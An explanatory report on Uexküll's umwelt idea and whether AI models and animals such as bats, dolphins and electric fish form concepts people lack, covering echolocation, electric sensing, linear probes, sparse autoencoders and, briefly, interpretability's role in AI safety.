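# Umwelt and non-human concepts: what animal senses, new-sense devices and AI trained on non-human data show

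## The umwelt idea and what a non-human concept would be

An umwelt (German for "environment"; the plural is umwelten) is the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on, as it appears to that organism. The Baltic German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) gave the word this meaning in a 1909 book. The geographer Friedrich Ratzel had already used it for the outside conditions that shape human societies, as Klinke (2023) notes in *Arguing With Jakob von Uexküll’s Umwelten*. For Uexküll, an umwelt instead belongs to an animal, so two animals in the same meadow each have their own.

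The umwelt idea also applies to AI models trained on data that no person perceives directly, such as hyperspectral images (which record light in many narrow wavelength bands), DNA sequences, particle detector pulses, and raw motion and heart sensor readings. From this data, a model might learn much the same categories people use, or it might learn distinctions that no human perceiver has ever made. Telling these apart requires precise wording, because "the model sees things people can't" has several meanings, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

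### Uexküll's tick

Uexküll's best-known animal is the tick of his 1934 book, translated into English as both *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* and *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*. After mating, the eyeless female climbs to the tip of a twig, guided by her light-sensitive skin. She may hang there for a very long time; Uexküll mentions ticks that went eighteen years without food. When a mammal passes below, she smells the butyric acid from its skin glands, the compound behind the smell of rancid butter, and lets go. If she lands on hair, its touch makes her run about until she reaches a bare patch, where the warmth of the skin makes her bore in and drink. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and must climb back up. Experimenters found that ticks would drink any liquid through an artificial membrane if it was at the right temperature.

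Each link in this sequence is what Uexküll called a functional circle. A property of an object sets off a sign in the animal's nervous system, which the animal treats as a mark on the object, a perceptual cue. The cue triggers a movement, and the movement ends the cue. For example, the smell makes the tick fall onto hair, and the touch of the hair then replaces the smell. Three such circles, one after another, make up nearly all of her world. A mammal's body gives off hundreds of other effects, but none of them is a cue for her. Uexküll called what an animal perceives its *Merkwelt* (perception world) and what it does its *Wirkwelt* (effect world). The umwelt is the two joined in a loop.

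A person watching all this sees a twig, a deer and a forest clearing. Uexküll called that wider scene the surroundings, and the umwelt only "a piece cut out of its surroundings". He added that the surroundings are themselves just the human umwelt. Nobody can step outside every umwelt to compare them. So when a researcher reports that an animal or a model misses something, or picks up something extra, the researcher is judging it against what human senses and instruments can detect.

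Uexküll drew on Kant's view that the mind supplies the form of experience, including space and time, and extended it to the body and to other animals. Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll’s Concept of Umwelt*, gives the example of the three semicircular canals of the inner ear, which Uexküll thought made the experience of three-dimensional space possible. Uexküll also rejected the view that an animal is a complicated machine. He insisted that there was always an operator, a subject who perceives and acts, so he would presumably have denied that any computer has an umwelt. He wrote a theory of the state as an organism, and in its 1933 edition he called on Hitler to fight the state's "parasites". Schnödl and Sprenger (2021), in *Uexküll’s Surroundings*, argue that nobody can separate the umwelt theory from these politics.

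Most researchers today use the word in a narrower sense than Uexküll did. Feiten points out that an umwelt can be a selection, the set of features that a species' senses and actions pick out of an environment, or a construction, a private world of experience. Experimenters can study the selection without taking a view on what it is like to be a tick. We can also apply this sense to AI models without first arguing about machine consciousness, and the rest of this report uses it.

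### From registering a difference to having a concept

Sensory access is the ability to register a physical difference. When someone opens a carton of spoiled milk, the nose responds to molecules given off by bacteria. A person with a heavy cold has lost this access. A feature is a quantity that a brain or model computes from its input and carries in its representation. For example, the brain computes from the nose's response how sour the milk smells compared with fresh milk.

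The person then decides whether the milk is off. Slightly sour milk and very sour milk both go down the sink, so "off" is a category, a grouping that treats different inputs as the same for some purpose. Most adults also know that fish and cooked rice go off. They can recognise spoiled food by lumps or mould as readily as by smell, and can work out that a broken fridge will have spoiled the yoghurt. For them "off" is a concept, meaning a category that a learner can reuse across tasks and contexts.

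A system can easily have the earlier steps without the later ones. A gas sensor wired to a buzzer registers the molecules and computes a voltage from them. In effect, it also sorts cartons into those that set it off and those that don't, but nobody would say it has the concept of spoilage. Uexküll's tick seems much the same. She groups together every mammal in the forest and, if an experimenter provides it, a warm liquid behind a membrane. No zoologist would group things that way, but she uses the grouping for only one purpose and in one fixed order, and nothing in Uexküll's account suggests that she could use it for anything else.

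A non-human concept is one that no existing human concept, or short combination of human concepts, picks out. The definition specifies short combinations because people can describe almost any grouping with enough words, if only by listing its members. There is no principled cut-off for how short a combination must be, and some cases will stay borderline.

The word "existing" also matters, because a concept that is non-human in this sense need not be beyond human understanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal up into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. Hardly anyone would add that way, but the concept isn't non-human, because mathematicians have had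 it for two centuries. A better candidate comes from work, cited in the same paper, that extracted novel concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, and taught them to top grandmasters. If no player had those concepts before, they were non-human until the grandmasters learned them.

### The argument for non-human concepts

The case for expecting such concepts from AI goes roughly like this:

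1. Sensors fix which differences a learner can register.
2. Of those differences, the learner keeps the ones that serve its objective and drops the rest.
3. Some AI models have sensors and objectives that humans lack.
4. So some AI models will probably sort the world along lines that no human perceiver uses.

An objective here is whatever training rewards, such as accurately predicting a missing stretch of DNA. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) is based on much the same ideas about sensors and objectives.

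A system's sensors limit what it can respond to, since a difference that never enters the system can't affect what it does. But sensing something humans can't doesn't guarantee a non-human concept. People have built spectrometers and radio receivers, and "ultraviolet" and "radio wave" are human concepts for things no human eye registers. A model could likewise take in data that no human body can sense and still arrive at categories found in a physics textbook.

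How much an objective leaves open is less clear. Perhaps many different objectives call for the same few variables, such as where the solid objects are, and then learners with quite different sensors would end up in similar places. And where engineers train a model to reproduce labels that people wrote, the objective is a human one, whatever the sensor. There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Unfamiliar sensors and objectives make unfamiliar features likely. Whether a system builds those features into categories, and whether it can reuse the categories elsewhere, is something to find out case by case. Four questions do most of the work, for animals and models alike:

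1. What does the system register?
2. What does it compute from that?
3. Do people already have a name for the result?
4. Does the result carry over to another sense or another task?

The tick registers butyric acid, hair and warmth, and as far as Uexküll's account goes, she computes little more than whether each is present. People would call the result "probably a mammal", and the tick doesn't apply it to anything new. A convincing non-human concept would be a result that people have no name for and that the system uses in a new situation.

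### How researchers look inside a model

Researchers usually have to study what an animal's nervous system computes through behaviour or electrodes. An AI model is easier to inspect. It is a long chain of arithmetic in which an input enters as numbers and each layer turns them into a new list of numbers, called activations. The pattern of activations that encodes an input is the model's representation of it. If two inputs produce nearly the same activations at some layer, later layers have little information to distinguish them.

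Many of the models at issue are foundation models, which are trained on a large, broad body of data and then used for many tasks. A common way to train one is to hide part of each input and adjust the network until it predicts the hidden part well, which doesn't require anyone to label the data. Foundation models are a natural place to look for non-human concepts because people have not given them a list of categories and because their representations are reused across tasks.

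The simplest tool for reading a representation is the linear probe. Suppose a model has learned from street recordings, and a researcher wants to know whether its representation carries the number of people talking. The researcher runs a few thousand clips through the model, saves the list of activations *h* for each clip, and counts the voices by ear. A computer then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

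*w* · *h* + *b*

The probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The weights and constant are chosen to bring this total as close as possible to the number of voices in each clip. If the formula also works on new clips, the number of voices can be read from the activations. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might work out the number itself from raw information in the activations.

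Sharkey and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only a correlation. The model may encode the number of voices without ever using it. They also point out that probing finds only concepts that people were already looking for and had defined well enough to label. This seriously limits its use in the search for non-human concepts, because even a hundred successful probes would show only that a hundred human concepts are present in the model, and would not reveal what else is there.

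A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. The reason for wanting one is that single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has a toy version: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, 2 and 3 bread. A network can pack in far more features than it has neurons this way, so long as only a few are active at once. The autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to undo the packing. Its first half turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, whose entries are called latents. Its second half tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. A typical version trains both halves to make

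‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ · (sum of the latents)

as small as possible, where *ĥ* is the rebuilt list and no latent can go below zero. The first term punishes bad copies. The second punishes latents for being active, with λ setting how heavily, so that most of them stay at zero for any given input. The researcher then looks at which inputs switch a given latent on and tries to say what they have in common.

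By mid-2024, researchers were doing this on models with billions of parameters (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In principle, a latent could stand for something nobody had thought to look for, which is what the search for non-human concepts needs, but the method can mislead in several ways. The autoencoder loses some of the information in the activations it copies. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from 16 million latents, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The latents also depend on the autoencoder's training data, and Barez and colleagues list among the method's known problems that the latents change from one training run to the next.

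The pressure towards few active latents can also produce odd ones. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that begin with "e", except "elephant", because another latent already covers elephants. Someone who didn't know the cause might take that latent for an alien category, but it is a by-product of the tool. The tool may not always be necessary either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's plain neurons gave as sparse a set of features as autoencoders did. A latent that nobody can name therefore needs further investigation before anyone calls it a non-human concept. It is more interesting if it appears again in a second training run, and if switching it on or off predictably changes what the model does.

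### Why it matters for AI safety

One proposal for using powerful AI safely depends on people being able to read what a model has learned. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes the proposal, which Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, calls microscope AI. Hubinger warns that the account is his own interpretation. People train a model to predict some body of data, never let it act in the world, and examine it to find out what it has learned. They then decide what to do with the knowledge. Olah thought this approach was unlikely to compete with AI that acts, but he had not quite given up on it. His guess was that models get easier to read as they improve, because weak ones lack the capacity to express a concept fully and use confused versions instead. Around human level, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become "quite alien". This was a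 hypothesis, and Hubinger's evidence that models get easier to read as they improve is a comparison of two image classifiers. If the hypothesis is right, people would struggle to read a model just where it knows something they don't, and any safety check that relies on recognising its concepts would fail there too. Hubinger was more hopeful, and suspected that an overseer with enough help might be able to read concepts that an unaided human could not. Models trained on genomes or detector pulses offer an early test, because some of their tasks have hardly any human level to pass. For example, nobody can tell how a protein folds by looking at its sequence.

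## Echolocation in bats and dolphins

Bats and dolphins find things in the dark, or in murky water, by making a sound and listening for its echo. Most of the sound is too high for people to hear, since human hearing stops at about 20 kilohertz (20,000 vibrations a second). But people know a lot about sonar because engineers have built it for ships since the First World War. That knowledge makes echolocation a good first case, because we can work out what a listener could learn from an echo and then check how much of it the animal's brain computes.

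### Distance and speed from an echo

The sound has to travel to the target and back, so for a target at distance *d* the echo arrives after

delay = 2*d* / *c*

where *c* is the speed of sound. In air that is about 343 metres a second, so a target one metre away returns an echo after 2/343 of a second, or about 5.8 milliseconds. Sound travels more than four times as fast in water. Harley and DeLong (2008), in *Echoic Object Recognition by the Bottlenose Dolphin*, put it at about 1,522 metres a second in sea water at 20°C, which means that a dolphin one metre from a fish hears the echo after only 1.3 milliseconds. The dolphin's click lasts less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the dolphin usually waits for the echo before it clicks again.

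The pitch of the echo depends on movement. If a bat is closing on its target at speed *v*, the echo comes back higher than the call, much as an approaching siren sounds higher than a parked one. This is the Doppler shift, and for a call of frequency *f* it comes to roughly

shift = 2*v* · *f* / *c*

When a bat flies towards an object at five metres a second, the echo of a 60-kilohertz call comes back about 1.75 kilohertz higher. This change of less than 3% is easiest to hear with a long, steady tone. A quick sweep through many frequencies is better for timing an echo because it marks a moment more precisely.

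### Inside the mustached bat's brain

Each call of the mustached bat, from the American tropics, combines a steady tone, the constant-frequency (CF) part, with a downward sweep, the frequency-modulated (FM) part. The bat produces these at four pitches at once, a fundamental and three overtones. The neurophysiologist Nobuo Suga, who spent decades recording from the bat's auditory cortex (the part of the brain's surface that handles hearing), numbered them CF1 to CF4 and FM1 to FM4.

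The bat uses the steady part of its call to measure speed. According to *Conjugating time and frequency*, its ear is especially sensitive to the returning CF2, at 60 to 63 kilohertz in one subspecies, and rather deaf to the slightly lower CF2 that it sends out. So the call doesn't drown out its echo. Suga found that this narrow band takes up a disproportionately large part of the auditory cortex, much as the centre of the retina does in the human visual cortex. When the bat speeds up, it lowers the pitch of its call so that the echo stays inside the band. An insect's beating wings then stand out as ripples in an otherwise steady tone.

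For distance, Suga found neurons that hardly respond to a call or an echo alone but fire strongly when the echo's sweep follows the call's sweep by a particular delay. *Evolution of the heteroharmonic strategy for target-range computation* shows that these neurons are arranged in order across the cortex, from those that prefer short delays near the front to those that prefer long delays further back, so the place where activity peaks corresponds to the target's distance. Other bats have such maps too. *Representation of three-dimensional space in the auditory cortex of the echolocating bat* reports recordings from 95 units in three bats of another species, 67 of which responded more strongly to call and echo together. Their preferred delays ran from 2.6 to 17 milliseconds, which by the formula above correspond to targets about 45 centimetres to 2.9 metres away.

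For bats that call only in sweeps, the standard explanation of why a neuron responds best to one delay between call and echo relies on loudness. Each sound first silences the neuron and then makes it briefly excitable, and a louder sound silences it for longer. The call is louder than the echo, so the neuron takes longer to become excitable after the call than after the echo. At the right delay, the two excitable periods coincide and together make the neuron fire. *Neural Processing of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats* notes that this model comes from experiments with artificial pairs of sounds, which are very different from what a flying bat hears.

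An unfamiliar neural code is weak evidence for an unfamiliar concept. Whatever it is like to be a bat, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, its cortex computes how far away a moth is and how fast the gap is closing. People have long had words for both, but the bat's code for them is much stranger. Human auditory cortex has a map of pitch but, as far as anyone knows, no map of distance that compares a person's own voice with its echo. Even related bats organize the code differently. In the mustached bat, neurons that compare different pairs of overtones form separate clusters, while in a smaller relative some of these groups mix, although both species arrange the neurons by echo delay from front to back. Someone who knew nothing about sonar might find a neuron that responds to "FM1, then FM2 seven milliseconds later" and have no idea what to call it, even though "something 1.2 metres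 away" would describe it well.

There is better evidence of a difference in what bats do with an echo once they have heard it. In *Echolocating bats detect but misperceive a multidimensional incongruent acoustic stimulus* (2020), researchers flew bats down a corridor with objects of various widths and echo strengths in the way. The bats crashed into large walls that gave weak echoes, even though their calls indicated that they had detected the walls. Most large things in a bat's life probably give strong echoes, so a large wall with a weak echo may not fall into the bat's category of obstacle, though almost anyone who could see the wall would count it as one.

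### Telling plants apart by their echoes

A leafy tree is harder to identify by echolocation than a moth, because each leaf sends back a small echo, the echoes overlap, and a slight change of angle can alter the mixture completely. In *Plant Classification from Bat-Like Echolocation Signals*, Yovel, Franz and colleagues (2008) tested whether one such combined echo is enough to identify the plant. They mounted an ultrasonic emitter and two receivers, to act as a bat's mouth and ears, on a tripod 1.5 metres from plants outdoors. The emitter produced a four-millisecond sweep from 140 down to 25 kilohertz. They recorded echoes from apple, spruce, beech and blackthorn, and from fields of maize, with 50 specimens of each and 25 angles per specimen.

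They turned each echo into a grid of 8,550 numbers showing its loudness at each frequency and moment, then compressed the grid to 250 numbers. They used these to train a linear classifier, which works like a linear probe but gives a yes-or-no answer, such as "spruce" or "not spruce". They tested it only on plants left out of the training data.

Given a random spruce echo and a random echo from another plant, the classifier rated the spruce echo as more spruce-like 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 95% for maize, 91% for blackthorn, 88% for apple and 81% for beech. When there were only two possible species, the figure ranged from 90% to 99%. The classifier did just as well on echoes from an angle the researchers had left out of the training data, which surprised them.

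The classifier relied on medium-scale structure, such as how much of one frequency band came back during a particular few milliseconds, rather than on the echo's overall length or fine texture. Spruce needles are too small to reflect the longer wavelengths well, so spruce echoes stood out by their lack of low frequencies. Maize echoes stood out by their timing, with one burst from the first row of plants and another from the second. For every plant except beech, a patch of the grid only five kilohertz high and five milliseconds long could be enough for a score of about 90%.

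A follow-up paper, *What a Plant Sounds Like* (Yovel, Stilz and colleagues, 2009), traced these differences to the plants. Leaf size affects which frequencies come back, and the spacing of leaves and branches affects the rhythm of the echo. When the researchers pulled leaves at random off a potted fig, the rhythm shifted from narrow spacings towards wide ones. Spacings of more than about ten centimetres differed most between species. They were also the most reliable guide to a plant's structure, because leaves that seem close together in the echo may be on opposite sides of the tree, at almost the same distance from the bat.

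In the 2008 study, the team recorded the species on different days and with different equipment settings, and a classifier given only background noise still beat chance. Such differences in recording conditions can easily mislead any classifier, so the team set to zero everything that was not well above the noise.

A computer did all this, so it shows that the echo contains the information and that simple arithmetic can extract it. Bats may well do something similar. Yovel and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which Natterer's bats learned to tell conifers from broad-leaved trees. But the categories in the study were botanical species, which the researchers supplied and the classifier learned to reproduce. Bats may have little use for species when they are finding their way, and the 2009 paper suggests that telling one particular tree from others of its kind may sometimes matter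 more.

Some groupings do seem to exist for the bats' benefit. *Multimodal Plant–Animal Communication* describes cacti with an ultrasound-absorbing zone that makes their flowers stand out to a bat's sonar. A person looking at the cactus would have no reason to notice this, but people can still easily describe the grouping in a few words, as "flower that echoes more than its surroundings".

### From echo to sight

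An animal shows cross-modal recognition if it can pick out by sight an object it has perceived only through sonar. Success means that what it learned was not tied to the sound.

Danilovich and Yovel (2019), in *Integrating vision and echolocation for navigation and perception in bats*, tested whether Egyptian fruit bats, which have good eyes as well as sonar, can recognize by sight objects they learned by echolocation. In complete darkness, the bats learned to land on one of two objects, one smooth and one with holes, for a reward. The researchers then turned on the lights and prevented the bats from using echoes, and the bats could still tell the objects apart. In a press release, *Fruit bats can transform echoes into images* (2019), Danilovich concludes that "their brains actually transformed echoes into visual images".

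That claim goes beyond what the experiment showed. A bat could pass by recognizing a single property, such as "has holes", that it can detect through either sense, and these bats had presumably had many chances to learn how objects with holes look and sound. The bats could tell a triangle from a cylinder by sight but not in total darkness. So some information about the surface carried over from sonar to vision, but the bats perceived three-dimensional shape only through vision.

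Dolphins seem to do better. *Dolphins can immediately recognize complex shapes* (Pack and Herman, 1996) describes two rounds of tests in which a dolphin matched objects across sonar and sight. The researchers tested sonar by putting objects underwater in an echo-absorbing box behind opaque Plexiglas. They tested sight by showing the objects on a television or in air, where dolphin sonar does not work. In the first round, published in 1995, the dolphin had to match 16 shapes in eight pairs, and recognised them immediately both from echo to sight and from sight to echo. Discover's *Seeing With Sonar* (1996) identifies her as Elele, an eight-year-old. For the second round, the researchers arranged some of the same shapes into 25 new pairs and counted only the first two trials with each pair. Elele got 49 out of 50 right from echo to sight and 44 out of 50 from sight to echo, where guessing would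 have given about 25.

Elele scored well, but by the second round she had already both seen and echolocated the shapes. She could have learned which echo goes with which appearance, as people learn which smell goes with a rose. Harley and DeLong also report that in later tests, she beat chance on only two of four pairs of unfamiliar objects.

Heidi Harley and two colleagues designed an experiment in 2003 to separate recognition from this kind of learned association. A male dolphin, Toby, worked with 18 sets of three junk objects. He inspected one object through one sense and then chose among all three through the other. Usually he got a fish for choosing the same object again. In six of the sets, though, the researchers rewarded him for swapping two of the objects, so that he had to choose a corkscrew after inspecting a pumpkin, and vice versa. If Toby was just learning which echo went with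 which sight, he should have learned the swaps as easily as the true matches. But on those trials he chose the identical object 498 times out of 672 (74%) and the rewarded object only 90 times (13%). He chose the third object almost as often as the rewarded one, so the fish seem to have influenced him very little. This is much stronger evidence than Elele's scores that a dolphin can recognise something about an object itself through both senses.

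It is less clear what that something is. Herman and Pack thought that Elele perceived whole shapes. Harley, Fellner and Losch (2013), in *Dolphin Echolocation Is Not Seeing with Sound*, tested this with sets of three objects built from the same plastic pipe parts, so that only the arrangement differed. Their dolphin matched these correctly 67% of the time by sight but only 45% with soft cups over his eyes, against 33% for guessing. His sonar was otherwise fine, since he scored 81% with it on junk objects that also differed in material, size and other ways. The study tested only one dolphin, but the result fits the fruit bats' trouble with the triangle and the cylinder. Perhaps Toby's matches depended on separate features, such as a corner or a thick part, and not on anything like a picture.

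Any such test can reveal only what both senses detect. If an echo had a texture that matched nothing visible, the animal could use it every day and the test would miss it. Toby's scores suggest that sonar does detect something extra. Averaged over all his sets, he was right 93% of the time when matching echo to echo, but 79% from echo to sight and 65% from sight to echo. Part of the gap may be due to practice, since the researchers always began a new set with the cross-modal trials. Part of it probably comes from what sonar can detect and eyes can't. For example, sound reflects off some internal surfaces, and dolphins can tell apart metal cylinders whose walls differ in thickness by a fraction of a millimetre.

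People can learn to hear thickness in echoes that have been slowed down. In one experiment that Harley and DeLong describe, researchers slowed echoes from cylinders 167 times, which lowered them from about 120 kilohertz to 719 hertz, within human hearing. Listeners then told the cylinders apart about as well as dolphins did in most comparisons, and said they used pitch and duration. *Human Listeners Provide Insights Into Echo Features Used by Dolphins* (DeLong, Au and colleagues, 2007) compared people's mistakes with a dolphin's on the same objects, because listeners who confuse the same things are probably using the same features. The dolphin seemed to rely on how the echo changed from one angle to the next rather than on overall loudness. The people did at least as well as the dolphin, which suggests that much of the difference between human listeners and dolphins on these tasks is access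 to the sound.

That may not be the full explanation. In an earlier study, also covered by Harley and DeLong's review, researchers measured the echoes from a dolphin's test objects, including their strength, duration, frequencies and other standard features. No single feature explained which objects the dolphin confused, and neither did a weighted sum of several. So the dolphin was using something the researchers had not measured, or combining what they had measured in a more complicated way. Whatever it used may have a simple description, but nobody has found one yet.

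### Maps made of echoes

A bat's sonar reaches only a short distance, but bats can find their way home from much further away. For *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats*, Goldshtein, Chen and colleagues (2024) caught wild Kuhl's pipistrelles, which weigh about six grams, and released them away from their roost in Israel's Hula Valley. They interfered with the bats' vision, smell and magnetic sense and tracked their flights. With echolocation alone, the bats could still work out where they were and navigate over several kilometres, though they did better when they could also see. SciTechDaily adds that the bats could not sense the roost directly from where they started. They meandered at first, probably to gather information, then flew straight towards it. This is hard to explain if a bat only follows a memorised sequence of turns, and it suggests that a bat can locate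 itself on a mental map from an unfamiliar starting point.

Memory can also override what a bat's sonar could pick up. In *Spatial priors affect sensory weighting in navigation and landing*, a 2025 study, Egyptian fruit bats learned where a perch was in the light and then had to find it in the dark. When the researchers moved the perch by 15 centimetres, the bats landed on it in half the trials and pointed their sonar at its new position in 5% of them. A bat gets little echo from an object it doesn't aim its sonar at, so its expectations partly determine what it senses.

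Nobody yet knows what a bat's map consists of. It could be a map of trees and roads, much like a person's. *Place recognition using batlike sonar* explores the possibility that a bat stores the echoes from each place as a template and later recognises the place from similar echoes, without working out which objects produced them. Such a bat might treat two places as alike that look different to a person, and tell apart two that look the same. Those groupings would be good candidates for non-human categories. If the bat also used them to plan new routes, they would start to look like concepts. But how a bat would build a map out of templates is still largely guesswork, and the pipistrelles' flights fit either kind of map.

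## Electric and magnetic senses in fish, turtles and birds

People can hear, although most bat and dolphin calls are too high for them. But people have nothing like the electric sense of some fish, which surround themselves with a weak electric field and detect how nearby objects distort it. People also don't consciously feel the Earth's magnetic field, which sea turtles and many birds use to navigate. If an unfamiliar sense were enough to produce unfamiliar concepts, these animals should have concepts that people lack.

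### Electric images

Peters's elephantnose fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, lives in murky rivers in West and Central Africa and hunts insect larvae at night. An organ of modified muscle cells near its tail emits short electric pulses, about 30 to 140 a second when the fish is swimming or inspecting something. Each pulse drives current through the water and the fish's skin, where receptors measure it. The receptors are densest on the head and on the long, movable chin.

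A piece of metal conducts better than river water, so current concentrates there and the skin facing it receives a stronger pulse. A piece of plastic has the opposite effect. Researchers call the patch of altered voltage on the skin an electric image. In *Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory‐motor integration*, Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera (2023) compare its profile to a Mexican hat. For metal, the pulse is stronger in the middle of the patch and slightly weaker around the rim.

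Nothing focuses this image the way a lens focuses light, so it gets blurrier as the object moves away. It also gets fainter, but faintness alone is a poor guide to distance, because a small nearby object can produce the same peak as a large distant one. In 1998 Gerhard von der Emde, a zoologist at the University of Bonn, and colleagues proposed that the fish uses both cues to judge distance, comparing the steepest slope at the edge of the image with the height of its peak.

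A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose the image keeps the same basic shape as the object moves away, and its width grows in proportion to the distance *d*. If the peak has height *A*, the steepest slope is *kA*/*d*, where *k* is a constant that depends on the shape of the image. Then

slope / peak = (*kA*/*d*) / *A* = *k*/*d*

A bigger object, or one that conducts better, strengthens the whole image but doesn't change the ratio, so the fish can get the distance from a single pulse. According to Skeels and colleagues, the ratio depends only on distance for most objects, whatever their size, shape or material. The fish make mistakes with the exceptions. Schwarz and von der Emde (2001), in *Distance discrimination during active electrolocation in the weakly electric fish Gnathonemus petersii*, called these mistakes "electrosensory illusions" and found that the fish learned to correct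 for them.

How the fish perceives shape is harder to explain. The outline of an electric image doesn't match that of the object, and researchers have struggled to find anything in a single image that indicates the object's shape. Skeels and colleagues think the fish infers shape from how the image changes as it moves around the object, for example by swimming back and forth beside it.

Von der Emde, Behr and colleagues (2010), in *3-Dimensional Scene Perception during Active Electrolocation in a Weakly Electric Pulse Fish*, tested weakly electric fish in complete darkness. The fish could judge an object's size at different distances, and most still recognised an object after it had been rotated, but they failed to recognise it when it was more than about four centimetres away. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* adds that the fish recognise a shape whether it is made of metal or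 plastic. Metal and plastic produce opposite electric images, so the fish must be responding to something the two images have in common.

### From the electric sense to sight

Elephantnose fish can also see, though not in much detail. In 2016 Sarah Schumacher, von der Emde and two colleagues tested whether the fish could use one sense to recognise an object they had learned with the other, as bats and dolphins can to some extent with sonar and sight. According to Neuroscience News' *Small Brain*, each of ten fish chose between two chambers, one with a sphere behind its entrance and the other with a cuboid, and got an insect larva for choosing correctly. The researchers tested the electric sense alone by working in complete darkness, and sight alone by using objects with the same electrical properties as the water.

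Elephantnose fish that had learned the task using either vision or their electric sense could do it with the other sense without further training. Researchers had previously shown this only in a few mammals, such as monkeys, dolphins and rats. The elephantnose fish, unlike these mammals, has no cerebral cortex. At distances up to about two centimetres, the fish relied on their electric sense when the two senses conflicted. Further away, they relied mostly on their eyes.

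A follow-up shows how strong that preference can be. In *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects*, Schumacher, Burt de Perera and von der Emde (2017) trained five fish with both senses available. All five scored over 93% when they could use only the electric sense. When the fish were given red jelly objects that they could see but not detect electrically, two scored 74% and 68%, and the other three did no better than chance. The researchers then silenced the electric organ in two of these three by cutting the spinal cord just in front of it, and those two fish scored 80% and 82% by sight. They had evidently learned what the objects looked like, but couldn't use this knowledge while their electric sense detected only water.

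As with the fruit bats, the fish may transfer only a single property between the senses, such as having corners. The follow-up also found signs that the fish relied on particular features when they used the electric sense and on outer dimensions when they used sight. Still, the 2016 result is good evidence that some of what a fish learns electrically isn't tied to the electric sense, although what carries over is shape, which people perceive too.

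### Electric colour

The electric sense also detects an object's resistance (how strongly it opposes a current) and capacitance (its ability to store charge), which eyes can't. The elephantnose fish's pulse has a positive and a negative phase. An object with resistance but almost no capacitance, such as a stone, makes the pulse stronger or weaker but hardly changes its shape. A capacitive object takes up charge and releases it a moment later, which distorts the pulse by changing one phase more than the other.

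Living things have capacitance because their cell membranes are thin layers that barely conduct, with salty fluid on both sides that conducts well, much like a manufactured capacitor. Stones and sand have no such membranes, and dead tissue loses the effect as its membranes break down. A distorted pulse therefore suggests that something alive is nearby, even under the sand.

The fish has two types of receptor for this. One responds to the strength of the pulse, and the other to strength and shape together, so the brain has to subtract one signal from the other to get the shape by itself. Human colour vision also relies on subtraction, between signals from different types of cone cell in the retina. This is one reason why researchers call the result electric colour, which they define as

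electric colour = change in waveform / change in amplitude

In *Electric-Color Sensing in Weakly Electric Fish Suggests Color Perception* (2018), Gottwald, Singh and colleagues measured this ratio by placing fish, water plants and insect larvae near an elephantnose fish and recording the pulse close to its skin. When they plotted the change in waveform against the change in amplitude, the points fell along five straight lines, one each for electric fish, other fish, water plants, midge larvae (the elephantnose fish's main food) and other insect larvae. A bigger or nearer animal shifted the point along its line but hardly ever off it, so the ratio indicated what kind of thing was there, while the waveform or amplitude alone did not.

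The researchers then tested whether the fish use the ratio. They buried a midge larva, a piece of plant stem or a metal rod in a sandbox. The three fish ate every larva they found, large or small, one or five millimetres deep, and seldom took anything else. Most of their mistakes were with plant stems whose size or depth made their electric colour similar to that of midge larvae.

In a second test, the team replaced the food with electronic components, which have no smell and give off no electricity of their own. Five fish sucked in capacitors with the electric colour of midge larvae 60% to 75% of the time. They took small resistors with the electric colour of other insect larvae 25% to 38% of the time, and never took bits of carbon or plastic, which have no electric colour. They took real midge larvae 93% to 100% of the time, so they probably also use smell or some other cue. But their attempts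 to eat capacitors suggest that electric colour is their main guide.

Electric colour is the strongest animal candidate for a perceived quality that people lack, because no human sense registers the physical difference involved and extracting it takes a separate computation. A person can read capacitance off a meter without knowing what it feels like to the fish, or whether it feels like anything. Electric colour is a weaker example of a non-human concept, because it can be defined in one short phrase and electrical engineers already had a similar idea, the phase angle, which describes how much a component shifts the timing of a current. It also mostly picks out groups that people recognise, such as midge larvae and water plants. Capacitors fall into the same group as midge larvae, but the fish encountered them only because an experimenter buried them there, much like the warm membrane that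 fooled Uexküll's ticks.

The evidence on whether the fish can use electric colour for anything new is mixed. Gottwald and colleagues suspected that the response to midge larvae is inborn, which would make the fish similar to the tick, because it was almost like a reflex and didn't change during the experiments, even though the capacitors were never food. But in *Collective Sensing in Electric Fish*, researchers rewarded fish for heading towards a resistive object and away from a capacitive one, the opposite of what would lead them to a larva. The fish learned this even when the useful information came only from an artificial copy of another fish's pulse, so they can use the difference between the two kinds of object for more than catching larvae. Stronger evidence would be a fish that learned an unfamiliar electric colour in one task and then used it, unprompted, in a different one.

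### How electric fish avoid jamming each other

Some South American electric fish produce a continuous wave instead of separate pulses. The wave of *Eigenmannia*, the glass knifefish, runs at several hundred cycles a second. This means a neighbour's signal can interfere with the fish's own, a problem eyes don't have because they give off no light.

If one fish discharges at 400 hertz and its neighbour at 404, the two waves drift in and out of step four times a second, so the total signal at the skin swells and fades at the same rate. This makes it harder for the fish to detect passing objects, which also change the signal slowly. In the jamming avoidance response, the fish with the higher frequency raises it and the other lowers its own, so that the swelling and fading becomes too fast to interfere much. *A model for studying the energetics of sustained high frequency firing* gives the typical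 shift as about 5 to 10 hertz for each fish.

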